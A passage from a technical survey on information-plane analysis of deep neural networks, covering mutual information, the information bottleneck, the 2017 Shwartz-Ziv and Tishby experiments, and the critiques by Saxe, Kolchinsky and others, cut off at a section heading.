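# Information-plane analysis of deep neural networks: the experiments, the critiques and the comparison with single-prediction explanations

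## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and the information plane

Information-plane analysis describes each layer of a deep neural network with two numbers, both in bits: how much an observer could learn from the layer's output about the network's input, and how much about the correct label. These numbers are the layer's coordinates on a plot, and its point moves during training. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed the idea in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that training first fits the labels and then compresses the input, and argued that the compression largely explains why networks do well on new data. Other researchers soon disputed both claims.

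The proposal aims to explain how networks with so many parameters generalise. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, gives the example of an image classifier with about 23 million adjustable parameters (the 2017 paper spells the author's name "Schwartz-Ziv"). Classical learning theory predicts that such a flexible model will fit its training examples too closely and fail on new ones, but in practice such models usually do only slightly worse on new examples. Listing all 23 million values would not explain why, but two well-chosen numbers per layer might.

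### Networks and training

A classifier takes an input, say the pixels of a photograph, and outputs a probability for each possible label. In between lie the hidden layers. Each layer is a row of neurons, and each neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer with its own weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. For layer k,

hₖ = σ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

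where h₀ is the input, Wₖ holds the weights, bₖ the biases, and σ is the activation function. Two choices of σ matter in the later disputes. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, so that very large sums all give nearly the same output. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums as they are, so it is flat on one side only.

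Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of labelled examples. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves every weight a small step that way. Using the whole training set for each step is slow, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random sample of the examples, called a mini-batch. This sampling makes the steps noisy, and the noise plays a part in the 2017 theory. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

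The goal of training is a low expected loss on new examples from the same source, and minimising the loss on the training examples is only a way to achieve this. The difference between the two losses is the generalisation error.

### Entropy and mutual information

Take four pictures, a, b, c and d, each equally likely to turn up. Pictures a and b show cats; c and d show dogs. Write X for the picture and Y for its label. The entropy of X,

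H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measures the uncertainty about X in bits. It is roughly the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions that settle which value X has. For the four pictures H(X) is 2 bits: one question to find out whether the picture shows a cat, another to pick one of the remaining two. For the label, H(Y) is 1 bit. Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely and zero when one value is certain.

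The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has learned Y. A person who hears "cat" still has two pictures to choose between, so H(X|Y) is 1 bit. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information here is 1 bit whichever way it is calculated. Knowing the label reduces the uncertainty about the picture from two bits to one, and knowing the picture reduces the uncertainty about the label from one bit to zero. Mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Unlike correlation, it also detects nonlinear dependence.

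Mutual information can also be written as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the form used in the bottleneck equations. The divergence D[p‖q] = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes it. Mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution p(x,y) from p(x)p(y), the joint distribution X and Y would have if they were independent.

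Two properties made mutual information attractive to Tishby's group. One is that invertible relabelling does not change it: I(X;Y) = I(ψ(X);φ(Y)) for any invertible functions ψ and φ. Reordering a layer's neurons, doubling all their outputs, or recoding them in any other way that could in principle be undone does not change the layer's two mutual information values. Two networks whose neurons respond to entirely different features can therefore occupy the same point in the information plane.

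Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge a drawback of this invariance. Randomly shuffling a finite set of inputs leaves all mutual information unchanged, so the measure cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. It also does not capture how hard the information is to extract. A layer may hold a full bit about the label in a form too scrambled for any practical later layer to use. As a remedy, in their 2017 paper they made the labels slightly random, with probabilities that depend on an input's distance from the boundary between the classes.

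The other property is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, so that the three form a chain X → Y → Z, then I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z). No processing of Y, clever or random, can add information about X that Y lacked. A network is a chain of this kind,

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Tₖ → Ŷ,

with Tᵢ for the output of layer i and Ŷ for the network's prediction. The true label stands at the head because the network computes T₁ from the picture alone, without access to the label. Two runs of inequalities follow:

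I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ).

Later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer loses. The chain also implies that I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T) at each layer, because all of a layer's information about the label comes from the input.

### Sufficient statistics and the bottleneck

In statistical terms, an ideal layer would keep a minimal sufficient statistic of the input X for Y. A summary S(X) is sufficient if it retains all the information X contains about Y, that is, if I(S(X);Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself is trivially sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't require a layer to discard anything. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. It sorts the inputs into the coarsest groups that lose no information about Y, and it has the smallest mutual information with X of any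 sufficient statistic. For the four pictures, the minimal sufficient statistic is "cat or dog".

Real data can rarely be compressed so neatly. If every picture had a slightly different probability of being labelled "cat", a sufficient statistic would have to distinguish all the pictures, and no compression would be possible. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) describe a related limit in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*: outside the class of distributions called exponential families, the dimension of a sufficient statistic depends on the sample size.

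*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) relaxed the requirement well before anyone applied the method to deep networks. The paper uses the example of speech, where a transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude below that of the sound wave but keeps the words and their meaning. Rate-distortion theory, the existing theory of lossy compression, requires a distortion function, a rule for how bad each kind of error is, and nobody knows the right one for speech. The 1999 paper instead defines what matters through a second variable, Y, so the words matter if Y is the transcript and the voice matters if Y is the speaker's identity.

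The information bottleneck (IB) problem is then to choose a representation T, through the probabilities p(t|x) of assigning input x to code t, so as to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalises each bit that T keeps about the input X. The second rewards each bit it keeps about the label Y, and β sets the weight of that reward relative to the penalty. At β = 0 the best choice is to send every input to the same code. As β grows, finer distinctions between inputs become worth keeping. An alternative is to minimise I(X;T) subject to I(T;Y) ≥ α. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy trace essentially this problem back to 1975 work by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used it for a different purpose. Unlike a minimal sufficient statistic, T may be a random function of X and may lose some of the information about the label.

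Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to p(t|x) to zero gives, for each input and code,

log [p(t|x)/p(t)] + β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] = a constant that depends only on x.

Solving for p(t|x), and adding the two bookkeeping rules that tie the distributions together, yields three equations that every optimal representation satisfies:

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

p(t) = Σₓ p(t|x) p(x)

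p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t).

The equations assign each input mostly to codes whose label probabilities resemble its own, and do so more strictly as β rises. Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The popularity of a code is the total share of inputs assigned to it, and its label probabilities are the average of its members' label probabilities. The equations are "self-consistent" because each distribution appears in the definition of another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes the place of the missing distortion function, and Tishby and colleagues stress that it emerges from the derivation instead of being chosen in advance. It is also the natural quantity, since its average over inputs and codes equals the label information lost in T, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y).

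One can solve the equations by starting from a guess and applying them in turn, repeatedly. The procedure always converges, but the solution may depend on the starting point and may not be the best one. It also requires the full joint distribution of inputs and labels, which is known for toy problems but almost never for photographs.

The information plane plots I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. The 1999 paper already used this name. The IB bound is the curve in this plane that shows the most information any representation can have about the label for each amount of information it has about the input. The curve rises but never steepens, so each additional bit about the input raises the maximum by at most as much as the previous bit did. Where the curve is smooth, its slope is 1/β. Researchers still use the bound as a yardstick, most recently for language models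 in *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026).

### Four representations worked by hand

Each representation below assigns each of the four pictures one code without randomness, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) equals the entropy of the code, H(T).

| Representation | Groups | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Cost, I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | a / b / c / d | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 − β |
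| Class only | ab / cd | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |
| Wrong pairs | ac / bd | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Constant | abcd | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The identity code keeps both bits about the picture, including the label. The class-only code keeps the label but discards which cat or which dog it was. Merging the wrong pairs also discards one bit, but each group then contains one cat and one dog, so knowing the group gives no information about the label. The constant code discards both bits.

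The class-only code's objective is one bit lower than the identity's at every β. It is also lower than the wrong pairs' when β is greater than 0, and lower than the constant's when β is greater than 1. So when a bit about the label is worth more than a bit about the input, the class-only code is the best of the four, and no other representation can beat it. No representation can have more than 1 bit about the label, because H(Y) is 1 bit, and none can have that bit with less than 1 bit about the input, because I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T). The class-only code reaches both limits and is also the minimal sufficient statistic.

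Running the self-consistent equations once on each row changes the identity and the wrong pairs but leaves the class-only code and the constant where they are. Under the identity, the codes for a and b have the same label odds, certain cat, so the first equation sends picture a to either of them with probability one half and never to the codes for c and d. The new representation still has four codes but no longer separates the two cats or the two dogs, and its point moves from (2, 1) to (1, 1). Under the wrong pairs, both codes have even odds of cat and dog, so every picture goes to each with probability one half. All information is lost, and the point drops to (0, 0). The constant satisfies all three equations even when β is 10 and the class-only code is clearly better, which is a small example of the non-uniqueness that Tishby and colleagues warned of.

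In this example, the IB bound rises at 45 degrees from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then runs flat. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that the bound has this shape whenever the input fully determines the label, as it does in most image classification. Every β above 1 then selects the same corner, so varying β does not trace the curve. Some points on the slope also correspond to uninteresting codes. For example, a code that reports the class with probability 0.5 and a blank otherwise lands at (0.5, 0.5), exactly on the bound. A layer that reaches the bound is therefore efficient, but it has not necessarily found any meaningful structure in its inputs.

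### From layers to a path

Tishby and Zaslavsky combined the two ideas. Every layer of a network is a representation of the input, so every layer has a point in the plane. By the data processing inequality, the point can't move right or up from one layer to the next. Joined in order, the points form a path from the input towards the prediction. A network for the four pictures might begin at (2, 1) and end at (1, 1). If a layer merged the wrong pairs, the path would drop to (1, 0), and no later layer could raise it.

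The 2015 paper contains no experiment. Its figure of the plane shows a hypothetical path for a typical network beside the IB bound. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that the bound could be used to evaluate every layer, whereas ordinary error rates measure only the output's performance. A good layer would keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the layer before it. The later experiments measure information about the input instead, but for a noise-free layer with finitely many possible outputs the two quantities are the same, since both equal H(T). As β increases, the optimal representation changes qualitatively at certain critical values, for instance by splitting one group of inputs into two, and they conjectured that the best places for layers are just past these changes.

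Tishby and Zaslavsky based their case for compression on an earlier theorem about finite samples. When I(T;Y) is estimated from n examples, the estimate can exceed the true value by an amount that grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is the number of different values T can take. They replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;T), the effective number of values. With this replacement, each extra bit about the input doubles the possible error, and making up for it takes four times as many examples. They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", but their argument does not establish this. The theorem concerns K, and the paper does not prove that the replacement is valid, though it is plausible. More importantly, an upper bound on the error that rises with I(X;T) does not show that the error itself rises.

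They also saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimum, and hoped for new ones that might. An ordinary training loss gives some support to that caution. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(T;Y), so the usual training rewards movement up the plane but not to the left. This is why the compression reported in 2017 came as a surprise. Kolchinsky's group adds that once a classifier makes no errors on its data, every layer must hold the full H(Y) bits about the label. The layers then lie on a horizontal line and can differ only in how much information they keep about the input.

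The information plane can show the path across layers at one moment or the path of a single layer across epochs. Most of the later experiments concern the path of a single layer. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) describes a rise in the estimate of I(T;Y) as fitting and a fall in the estimate of I(X;T) as compression. The distinction between the estimate and the true value matters because the true I(X;T) is usually infinite in a noise-free network with continuous inputs.

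All of this depends on treating a layer's neurons jointly, as one random variable, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call their "first important insight". Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that the layer had learned nothing about the label. Suppose a layer has two neurons that output 0 or 1, and it encodes the four pictures with a as 00, b as 11, c as 01 and d as 10. The first neuron groups a with c and b with d, and the second groups a with d and b with c. Each neuron alone is at (1, 0), with no information about the label, because it groups each cat with a dog. The layer as a whole is at (2, 1) and has all the information about the label, since equal digits mean cat and different digits mean dog.

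Treating a layer's neurons jointly also limits what the plane can explain. Both coordinates are averages over all inputs, and they measure how much information the whole layer keeps. They don't show which neuron keeps it or what the network did with a particular input. Geiger accordingly groups information-plane analysis with theories that explain networks to machine-learning experts, and separates these from tools that explain individual decisions to a network's users.

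## The 2017 experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby

The 2015 figure showed a hypothetical path. To plot a real one, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby needed to know the full joint distribution of a task's inputs and labels, because both coordinates of the information plane depend on it. They invented a task with only 4,096 possible inputs, trained many small networks on it, and found each layer's coordinates by counting.

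### The task

Each input consists of 12 binary digits, which mark 12 points spread evenly over a sphere as on or off. All 2¹² = 4,096 patterns are equally likely, so the input entropy H(X) is exactly 12 bits. Rotating the sphere doesn't change a pattern's label. The patterns fall into 64 groups, called orbits, and patterns in the same orbit can be rotated into one another.

A pattern's orbit predicts its label as well as the whole pattern does, so the orbit is a sufficient statistic for the label. Identifying one of the 64 orbits takes at most 6 bits. A network could therefore compress the input by discarding at least half of its 12 bits of information without losing accuracy.

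Shwartz-Ziv gives the labelling rule in more detail in the thesis. It treats a pattern as a function f on the sphere and breaks it into spherical harmonics, which do for a sphere what sine waves of different frequencies do for a sound:

f(θ,φ) = Σₗ Σₘ aₗₘ Yₗₘ(θ,φ).

Here the Yₗₘ are fixed waves, l is the frequency, and the coefficients aₗₘ measure how much of each wave the pattern contains. Turning the sphere changes the individual coefficients but not the total energy at each frequency. The rule combines these energies into one number,

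s(x) = √(‖a₀‖² + ‖a₁‖² + …),

and compares it with a threshold c. A hard rule would assign label 1 whenever s(x) exceeds c. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby softened it into a probability:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s(x) − c))).

Patterns far above the threshold almost always get label 1, patterns far below it almost never do, and patterns close to it get a partly random label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose c so that about half the labels are 1, and made γ large enough to keep I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits. The labels are nearly deterministic, because only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty remain once the pattern is known, which means the less likely label comes up at most about once in 200 draws.

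Neither text states the values of γ and c, or how many frequencies enter the sum. Anyone repeating the experiment would do better to start from the data supplied with *IDNNs*, a Python library that implements the training and the information measurements. Later researchers reused the dataset often enough that it got a name, which is SZT in Geiger's review.

### The networks

The networks are fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. All neurons use tanh except those in the final layer, which use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. The standard network has layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Training uses SGD and the cross-entropy loss. It includes no explicit regularisation, meaning no added penalty or other device to keep the network simple, so any simplification of the representations must come from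 ordinary training.

Some details of the experiment are unclear. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe all seven widths as hidden layers, but the caption of one of their main figures lists 12-10-8-6-4-2-1, with the 12 as the input and the 1 as the output. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and the 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 network. Their plot shows six layers, which suggests that the 12 is the input here too. They used two sigmoid output neurons and mini-batches of 256 patterns, a batch size that the main text of the 2017 paper omits. Their tanh network reproduced the two phases, so the basic observation does not depend on the unclear details.

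Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran the training 50 times for each condition, each time with new random starting weights and a new random sample of training patterns. They followed each run for about 10,000 epochs.

### Counting the bits

The measurement at a given epoch goes as follows.

1. Feed all 4,096 patterns through the network, including those outside its training sample.
2. Cut each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals, and replace every output by the number of its interval.
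3. Treat the list of interval numbers across a layer as the layer's value, t. Two patterns that produce the same list count as having the same representation.
4. Count the patterns that share each value. Dividing by 4,096 gives p(t), and since each pattern produces exactly one value, I(X;T) equals H(T).
5. Average the label probabilities of the patterns that share a value. This gives p(y|t), and from it I(T;Y).

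(The paper calls the outputs "arctan", evidently a slip for tanh, since arctan outputs go beyond −1 and 1.)

If every pattern produces its own list, I(X;T) is the full 12 bits. If the patterns merge in pairs, it is 11. A layer of ten neurons has 30¹⁰ possible lists, about 590 trillion, for 4,096 patterns, so patterns rarely share a list unless the outputs bunch together. A layer of two neurons has only 900 possible lists, so its I(X;T) can never exceed 9.8 bits. In this experiment, I(X;T) falls only when the patterns become concentrated in fewer lists. The later dispute centred on whether the network loses anything when that happens.

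The count covers every pattern and uses the true label probabilities, so I(T;Y) measures how much information the layer carries about labels in general, not just those in the training sample. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore treat it as a proxy for performance on new data.

### Fitting, then compression

With random initial weights, the early layers keep most of the information about both the input and the label, while the deeper layers lose much of it. Over the first few hundred epochs, I(T;Y) rises in every layer. I(X;T) then falls for the remaining thousands of epochs, so the layers' paths in the information plane bend to the left. Snapshots at 0, 400 and 9,000 epochs show all 50 networks following similar paths and ending close together, so the researchers felt justified in averaging them.

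The loss rewards the rise in label information but not the compression. The weights also grew considerably towards the end of training, whereas some common forms of regularisation would have shrunk them. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase their main result and believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

Their own comparison of training-set sizes complicates that belief. They trained networks on 5%, 45% and 85% of the patterns (roughly 200, 1,840 and 3,480). The fitting phase looked much the same with 5% as with 85%. During the compression phase, label information mostly kept rising in the networks trained on 85%, but fell significantly in those trained on 5%. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this fall as overfitting, attributed it largely to the compression itself, and said that stopping training early could avoid it. At the least,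 compression isn't sufficient for generalisation, since it accompanied good generalisation when data were plentiful but did harm when they were scarce.

A finer series, with samples from 3% to 85% of the patterns, supports the same conclusion. With more training data, the layers ended higher in the information plane, closer to the IB bound. The earliest layers hardly moved, because they keep most of the information even with random weights. In the middle layers, more data led to higher I(X;T), which the researchers attributed to a larger sample making more details of the input relevant. Across sample sizes, then, the networks that generalised better had compressed their middle layers less.

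### The change in the gradients

To explain the compression phase, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked at the training steps themselves. Each mini-batch yields a slightly different gradient. For every layer they compared the average gradient with its variation from one mini-batch to the next. With L for the loss and W for the layer's weights, the thesis defines the two quantities as

M = ‖mean(∂L/∂W)‖ and S = ‖std(∂L/∂W)‖,

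where the mean and standard deviation run over mini-batches and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares over all weights in the layer. The ratio M/S is the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient.

Early in training, the mean of the gradients across mini-batches (M) is much larger than their standard deviation (S). Different mini-batches give similar gradients, so the weights move steadily in one direction. Near epoch 350, S becomes larger than M, and from then on the gradients look like random noise with a very small average. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby named the two phases drift and diffusion. The change between them happens at about the same epoch as the leftward bend in the information plane.

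The thesis adds a test of this coincidence. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby varied the mini-batch size and recorded, for each size, when compression began and when the signal-to-noise ratio changed fastest. The two times rose together, roughly linearly. This shows that the events are linked in time, but not that one causes the other, because the mini-batch size also affects how quickly the training error falls, and that alone could shift both.

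### How noise might compress

The proposed mechanism connects the gradients to the information plane in five steps.

1. During drift, the large average gradients quickly reduce the training error, and I(T;Y) rises in every layer.
2. Once the error is small, the average gradient almost vanishes, and the differences between mini-batches dominate. The weights then wander at random, like a particle suspended in a liquid, but only among settings that keep the training error low.
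3. Over a long time, such a random walk spreads out as widely as its constraint permits. In technical terms, a Fokker–Planck equation describes the walk, and its long-run distribution over the weights has the maximum entropy compatible with the training error.
4. Weights that are as random as possible make the input as uncertain as possible to someone who sees only the layer's output. That is, they maximise H(X|T).
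5. The entropy of the input is fixed at 12 bits, and I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), so a rise in H(X|T) is a fall in I(X;T).

Steps 1 and 5 are uncontroversial, and step 2 matches the measured gradients. The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. The entropy in step 3 concerns which weights a training run might reach, while H(X|T) concerns which input produced a given output in one network whose weights are known. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not derive one from the other and referred to a rigorous analysis elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues rejected the inference and found compression even in training without random mini-batches.

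The mechanism also does not explain why different layers stop at different places in the plane. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted that the layers have different amounts of gradient noise, but found that this was not enough to explain the difference, because the noise changes and eventually declines. They suggested instead that random processes slow down near the critical values of β, where the optimal representation changes qualitatively, so layers would tend to get stuck there. This would fit the 2015 conjecture about the best places for layers, though the experiment did not test it.

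### Why depth would save time

A network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can in principle represent the same rule as a deep one, so the benefit of extra layers needs an explanation. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns, again with 50 runs each. With one hidden layer, the output still had not reached a good level of information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while with six it had all the relevant information within 400. Networks with five or six hidden layers needed about half as many epochs as networks with four.

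They also observed that the deepest, narrowest layers compressed first and seemed to make the earlier ones compress too. Widening a layer brought no benefit. In the deeper networks, the first hidden layer, with 12 neurons, stayed in the upper right corner of the plane, retaining all the information about the input. This seems to conflict with their statement, in the same list of results, that all hidden layers compress given enough training.

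Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby explain the saving through diffusion. A cloud of randomly wandering particles widens in proportion to the square root of time, and its entropy grows with the logarithm of its width. Entropy therefore grows only logarithmically with time, so the time needed grows exponentially with the entropy gained. If compression by ΔI works like this, it takes on the order of exp(ΔI) epochs, ignoring a constant that depends on the speed of diffusion.

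Now suppose that K layers share the work, so that layer k only has to compress the already compressed output of the layer before it, by a smaller amount ΔIₖ. The total compression is the sum of these amounts, but the time is a sum of exponentials instead of the exponential of a sum:

exp(ΔI₁ + ΔI₂ + … + ΔIₖ) ≫ exp(ΔI₁) + exp(ΔI₂) + … + exp(ΔIₖ).

For example, if each bit of compression doubles the time, removing 9 bits in a single layer takes 2⁹ = 512 units of time. Three layers that remove 3 bits each take 3 × 2³ = 24 units in total. Each epoch takes more computation in a deeper network, but the amount grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Splitting the compression across layers saves time even without exponential growth, as long as the time needed grows more than proportionally with the compression.

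The inequality is sound, but applying it to networks requires the diffusion mechanism and the assumption that each layer's compression is a separate process of this kind. The measured saving in training time is large, but it follows a power law rather than an exponential. In the thesis, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby counted the iterations that networks with one to five hidden layers needed to reach 98% accuracy, and found that the number fell by a factor of k^(1/0.55) for k layers. By that formula, doubling the number of layers cuts the training time by a factor of about 3.5, and going from one layer to five cuts it by a factor of about 19. The experiment does not show that compression causes the saving, since adding layers changes a network in other ways too.

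### Do the layers reach the IB bound?

A layer that solves the bottleneck problem must satisfy the self-consistent equations for some value of β. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this for each layer of a trained network. They took the label probabilities p(y|t) from the binned outputs and inserted them into the first equation, which gives the optimal assignment of inputs to codes, p(t|x), for any chosen β. They then searched for the β that minimized the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between this optimal assignment and the layer's actual one. Finally, they compared the layer's position in the plane with the IB bound, which they could compute because they knew the true distribution.

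The five layers that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted lay very close to the bound. The slope of the bound at each layer's position also agreed with 1/β for the β found in the search. This β decreased from the early layers to the deep ones. They concluded that trained layers satisfy the bottleneck equations within numerical precision, and that deep learning essentially finds approximate minimal sufficient statistics.

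On this task the bound is almost flat from 1 bit to 12 bits about the input, so any layer that predicts labels well will be close to it, however much or little the layer has compressed. Even the raw input lies on the bound. A code that records only which side of the threshold a pattern falls on has at most 1 bit about the input. The softened label disagrees with this code at most about once in 200 draws, so the code has at least 0.95 bits about the label. The maximum for any code is 0.99 bits, so the bound rises by no more than about 0.04 bits over that range. The agreement between the slopes is a more demanding test than closeness to the bound.

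Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that deeper layers trade label information for compression, which spreads the layers along the bound. Kolchinsky and colleagues later showed that this spread depends on randomness in the labels. When the input fully determines the label, a network that makes no errors has no such trade-off, because all its layers hold the same label information and so lie on one horizontal line in the information plane. Different values of β then no longer give a separate point for each layer.

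The softened labels avoid this problem. The sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so every pattern has some chance of either label, which guarantees that the bound curves throughout its rising part. Each β then has its own point, and a strict trade-off between layers is possible. But Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that an approximate form of the problem remains when labels are almost deterministic. On the 2017 task, if a network always predicts the more likely label, each layer has at least 0.95 of the available 0.99 bits, so the layers can trade away about 0.04 bits between them. A larger drop from one layer to the next would mean the network is making avoidable errors.

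To test ordinary labels, Kolchinsky's group used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with a two-neuron bottleneck, added noise there to keep I(X;T) finite, and penalised I(X;T) with varying strength. This produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, with the bottleneck keeping about 11.5 bits of information on the input; one tight cluster for each digit; and a single cluster with no information. Penalising the square of I(X;T) instead produced intermediate solutions, but their groupings were arbitrary. One run put the digits 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and the other eight together, while other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

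With no penalty, the network predicted almost perfectly, and its bottleneck kept information irrelevant to the digit's identity. Kolchinsky and colleagues say that their argument about layers neither proves nor disproves that SGD favours compression. But it does imply that the 2017 trade-off between layers should not carry over to tasks where each image has one correct label and the network learns to predict it.

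### What the results were said to mean for interpretation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks that ended at nearly the same points in the information plane, yet neurons in the same layer had almost uncorrelated incoming weights. They inferred that a huge number of different networks, exponential in the number of weights, perform the task about equally well, and that interpreting single weights or neurons "can be meaningless". In the thesis version, the wording is "are meaningless".

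The evidence supports the narrower claim that, if training could have produced many other networks, the task does not determine what any particular neuron does, and a description of one neuron won't transfer to another network. But a neuron can still have a definite role in the network that training did produce, and explaining why that network gave a certain answer may require knowing that role. The information plane can't show whether a neuron has such a role, because a layer's coordinates stay the same under any invertible recoding, including recodings that would make every neuron easy to interpret.

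Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby ended with four questions about how far their findings extend. One was whether other rules and architectures behave the same way. They had tried one other rule, a committee machine, in which several simple units vote on the label. It lacks spherical symmetry, but it gave the same two phases, with somewhat faster compression. Another question was whether noise could produce compression in other kinds of models. They believed that single-layer networks lack the mechanism, but thought that layered models such as random forests might have it.

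The theory's ambitions depended most on whether the results held in larger networks. On MNIST, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby checked only the gradients, and found the same change from drift to diffusion. They argued that this change was enough for compression to occur, but that assumes the mechanism in question. They left direct measurement of the information in large networks until better estimators were available. They also suspected that SGD is wasteful during the long diffusion phase and that simpler random searches, perhaps combined with the bottleneck equations, could do the same work faster. Their broadest claim was that compression and convergence to the bound could explain the success of deep learning if the findings held for general networks and tasks.

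## The critique by Saxe and colleagues, and the replies

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured information almost entirely in tanh networks trained on one synthetic task. Saxe and colleagues varied the activation function, the training method and the data, and tested three claims separately: that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the random, diffusion-like steps of SGD cause the compression. They concluded that none of the three holds in general. Their paper appeared in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and an extended version followed in 2019.

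All three claims depend on measurements of I(X;T). In a network without noise, the true value is usually either infinite or constant, so a measured curve that rises and falls gets its shape partly from the method of measurement.

### Infinite or constant information

A single tanh neuron with one real-valued input gives a different output for each input, so the exact output determines the exact input. Each additional binary digit of the output gives about one more bit of information about the input. Because there is no last digit, the mutual information between input and output is infinite.

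Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that this happens in most ordinary networks. Their theorem requires the inputs to vary continuously, with a probability density, over at least some region. The activation function must also either have a positive slope everywhere, as tanh and the sigmoid do, or change distances only by factors within fixed limits. Leaky ReLU, which has a gentle slope where ReLU is flat, meets the latter requirement. I(X;T) is then infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weights (randomly drawn weights are an exception with probability zero). The theorem does not cover plain ReLU, because its flat side can send a whole region of inputs to the same output, and the information can then be finite.

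In practice, researchers measure information on a finite set of N distinct inputs, which they treat as equally likely, so the input entropy is log₂ N bits. In most networks, every layer gives each input its own output, so I(X;T) is also log₂ N. Amjad and Geiger point out that this value changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing an output. The 2017 task has only 4,096 possible inputs, so its true I(X;T) was always finite, but an exact count would have shown almost no change.

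Saxe and colleagues repeated the measurement at the computer's full precision, which allows each neuron roughly 2³² values instead of 30. Most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the last and smallest tanh layers compressed. This happened near the end of training, when their outputs came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different outputs to the same number.

A researcher has to blur the outputs to get a curve that varies more than this. Binning does it by rounding. The other common way is to add noise only for the measurement and measure T = h + ε, where h is the layer's real output and ε is random. The network itself passes the unrounded, noise-free outputs to the next layer. Amjad and Geiger conclude that when the true mutual information is infinite, an estimate of it reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information itself.

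Blurring also removes the two properties that made mutual information attractive in the first place. One is that invertible recoding leaves it unchanged. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one hidden neuron, which computes h = w₁X and then the prediction w₂h. Dividing w₁ by some number c and multiplying w₂ by c changes no prediction, so all networks in this family generalise identically. But with noise of variance σ² added to h, and an input of variance 1, the information is

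I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w₁² / (c²σ²)).

For w₁ = 3 and σ² = 1, this is 1.66 bits when c is 1 and 0.5 bits when c is 3. (The paper's own version of the formula lacks the factor ½, which affects the scale but not the argument.)

The data processing inequality also no longer holds. It would hold if the noise added to one layer carried through to the next, but the analysis adds fresh noise to each layer's noise-free output. A later layer can therefore appear to have more information about the input than an earlier one.

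### One neuron, 30 bins

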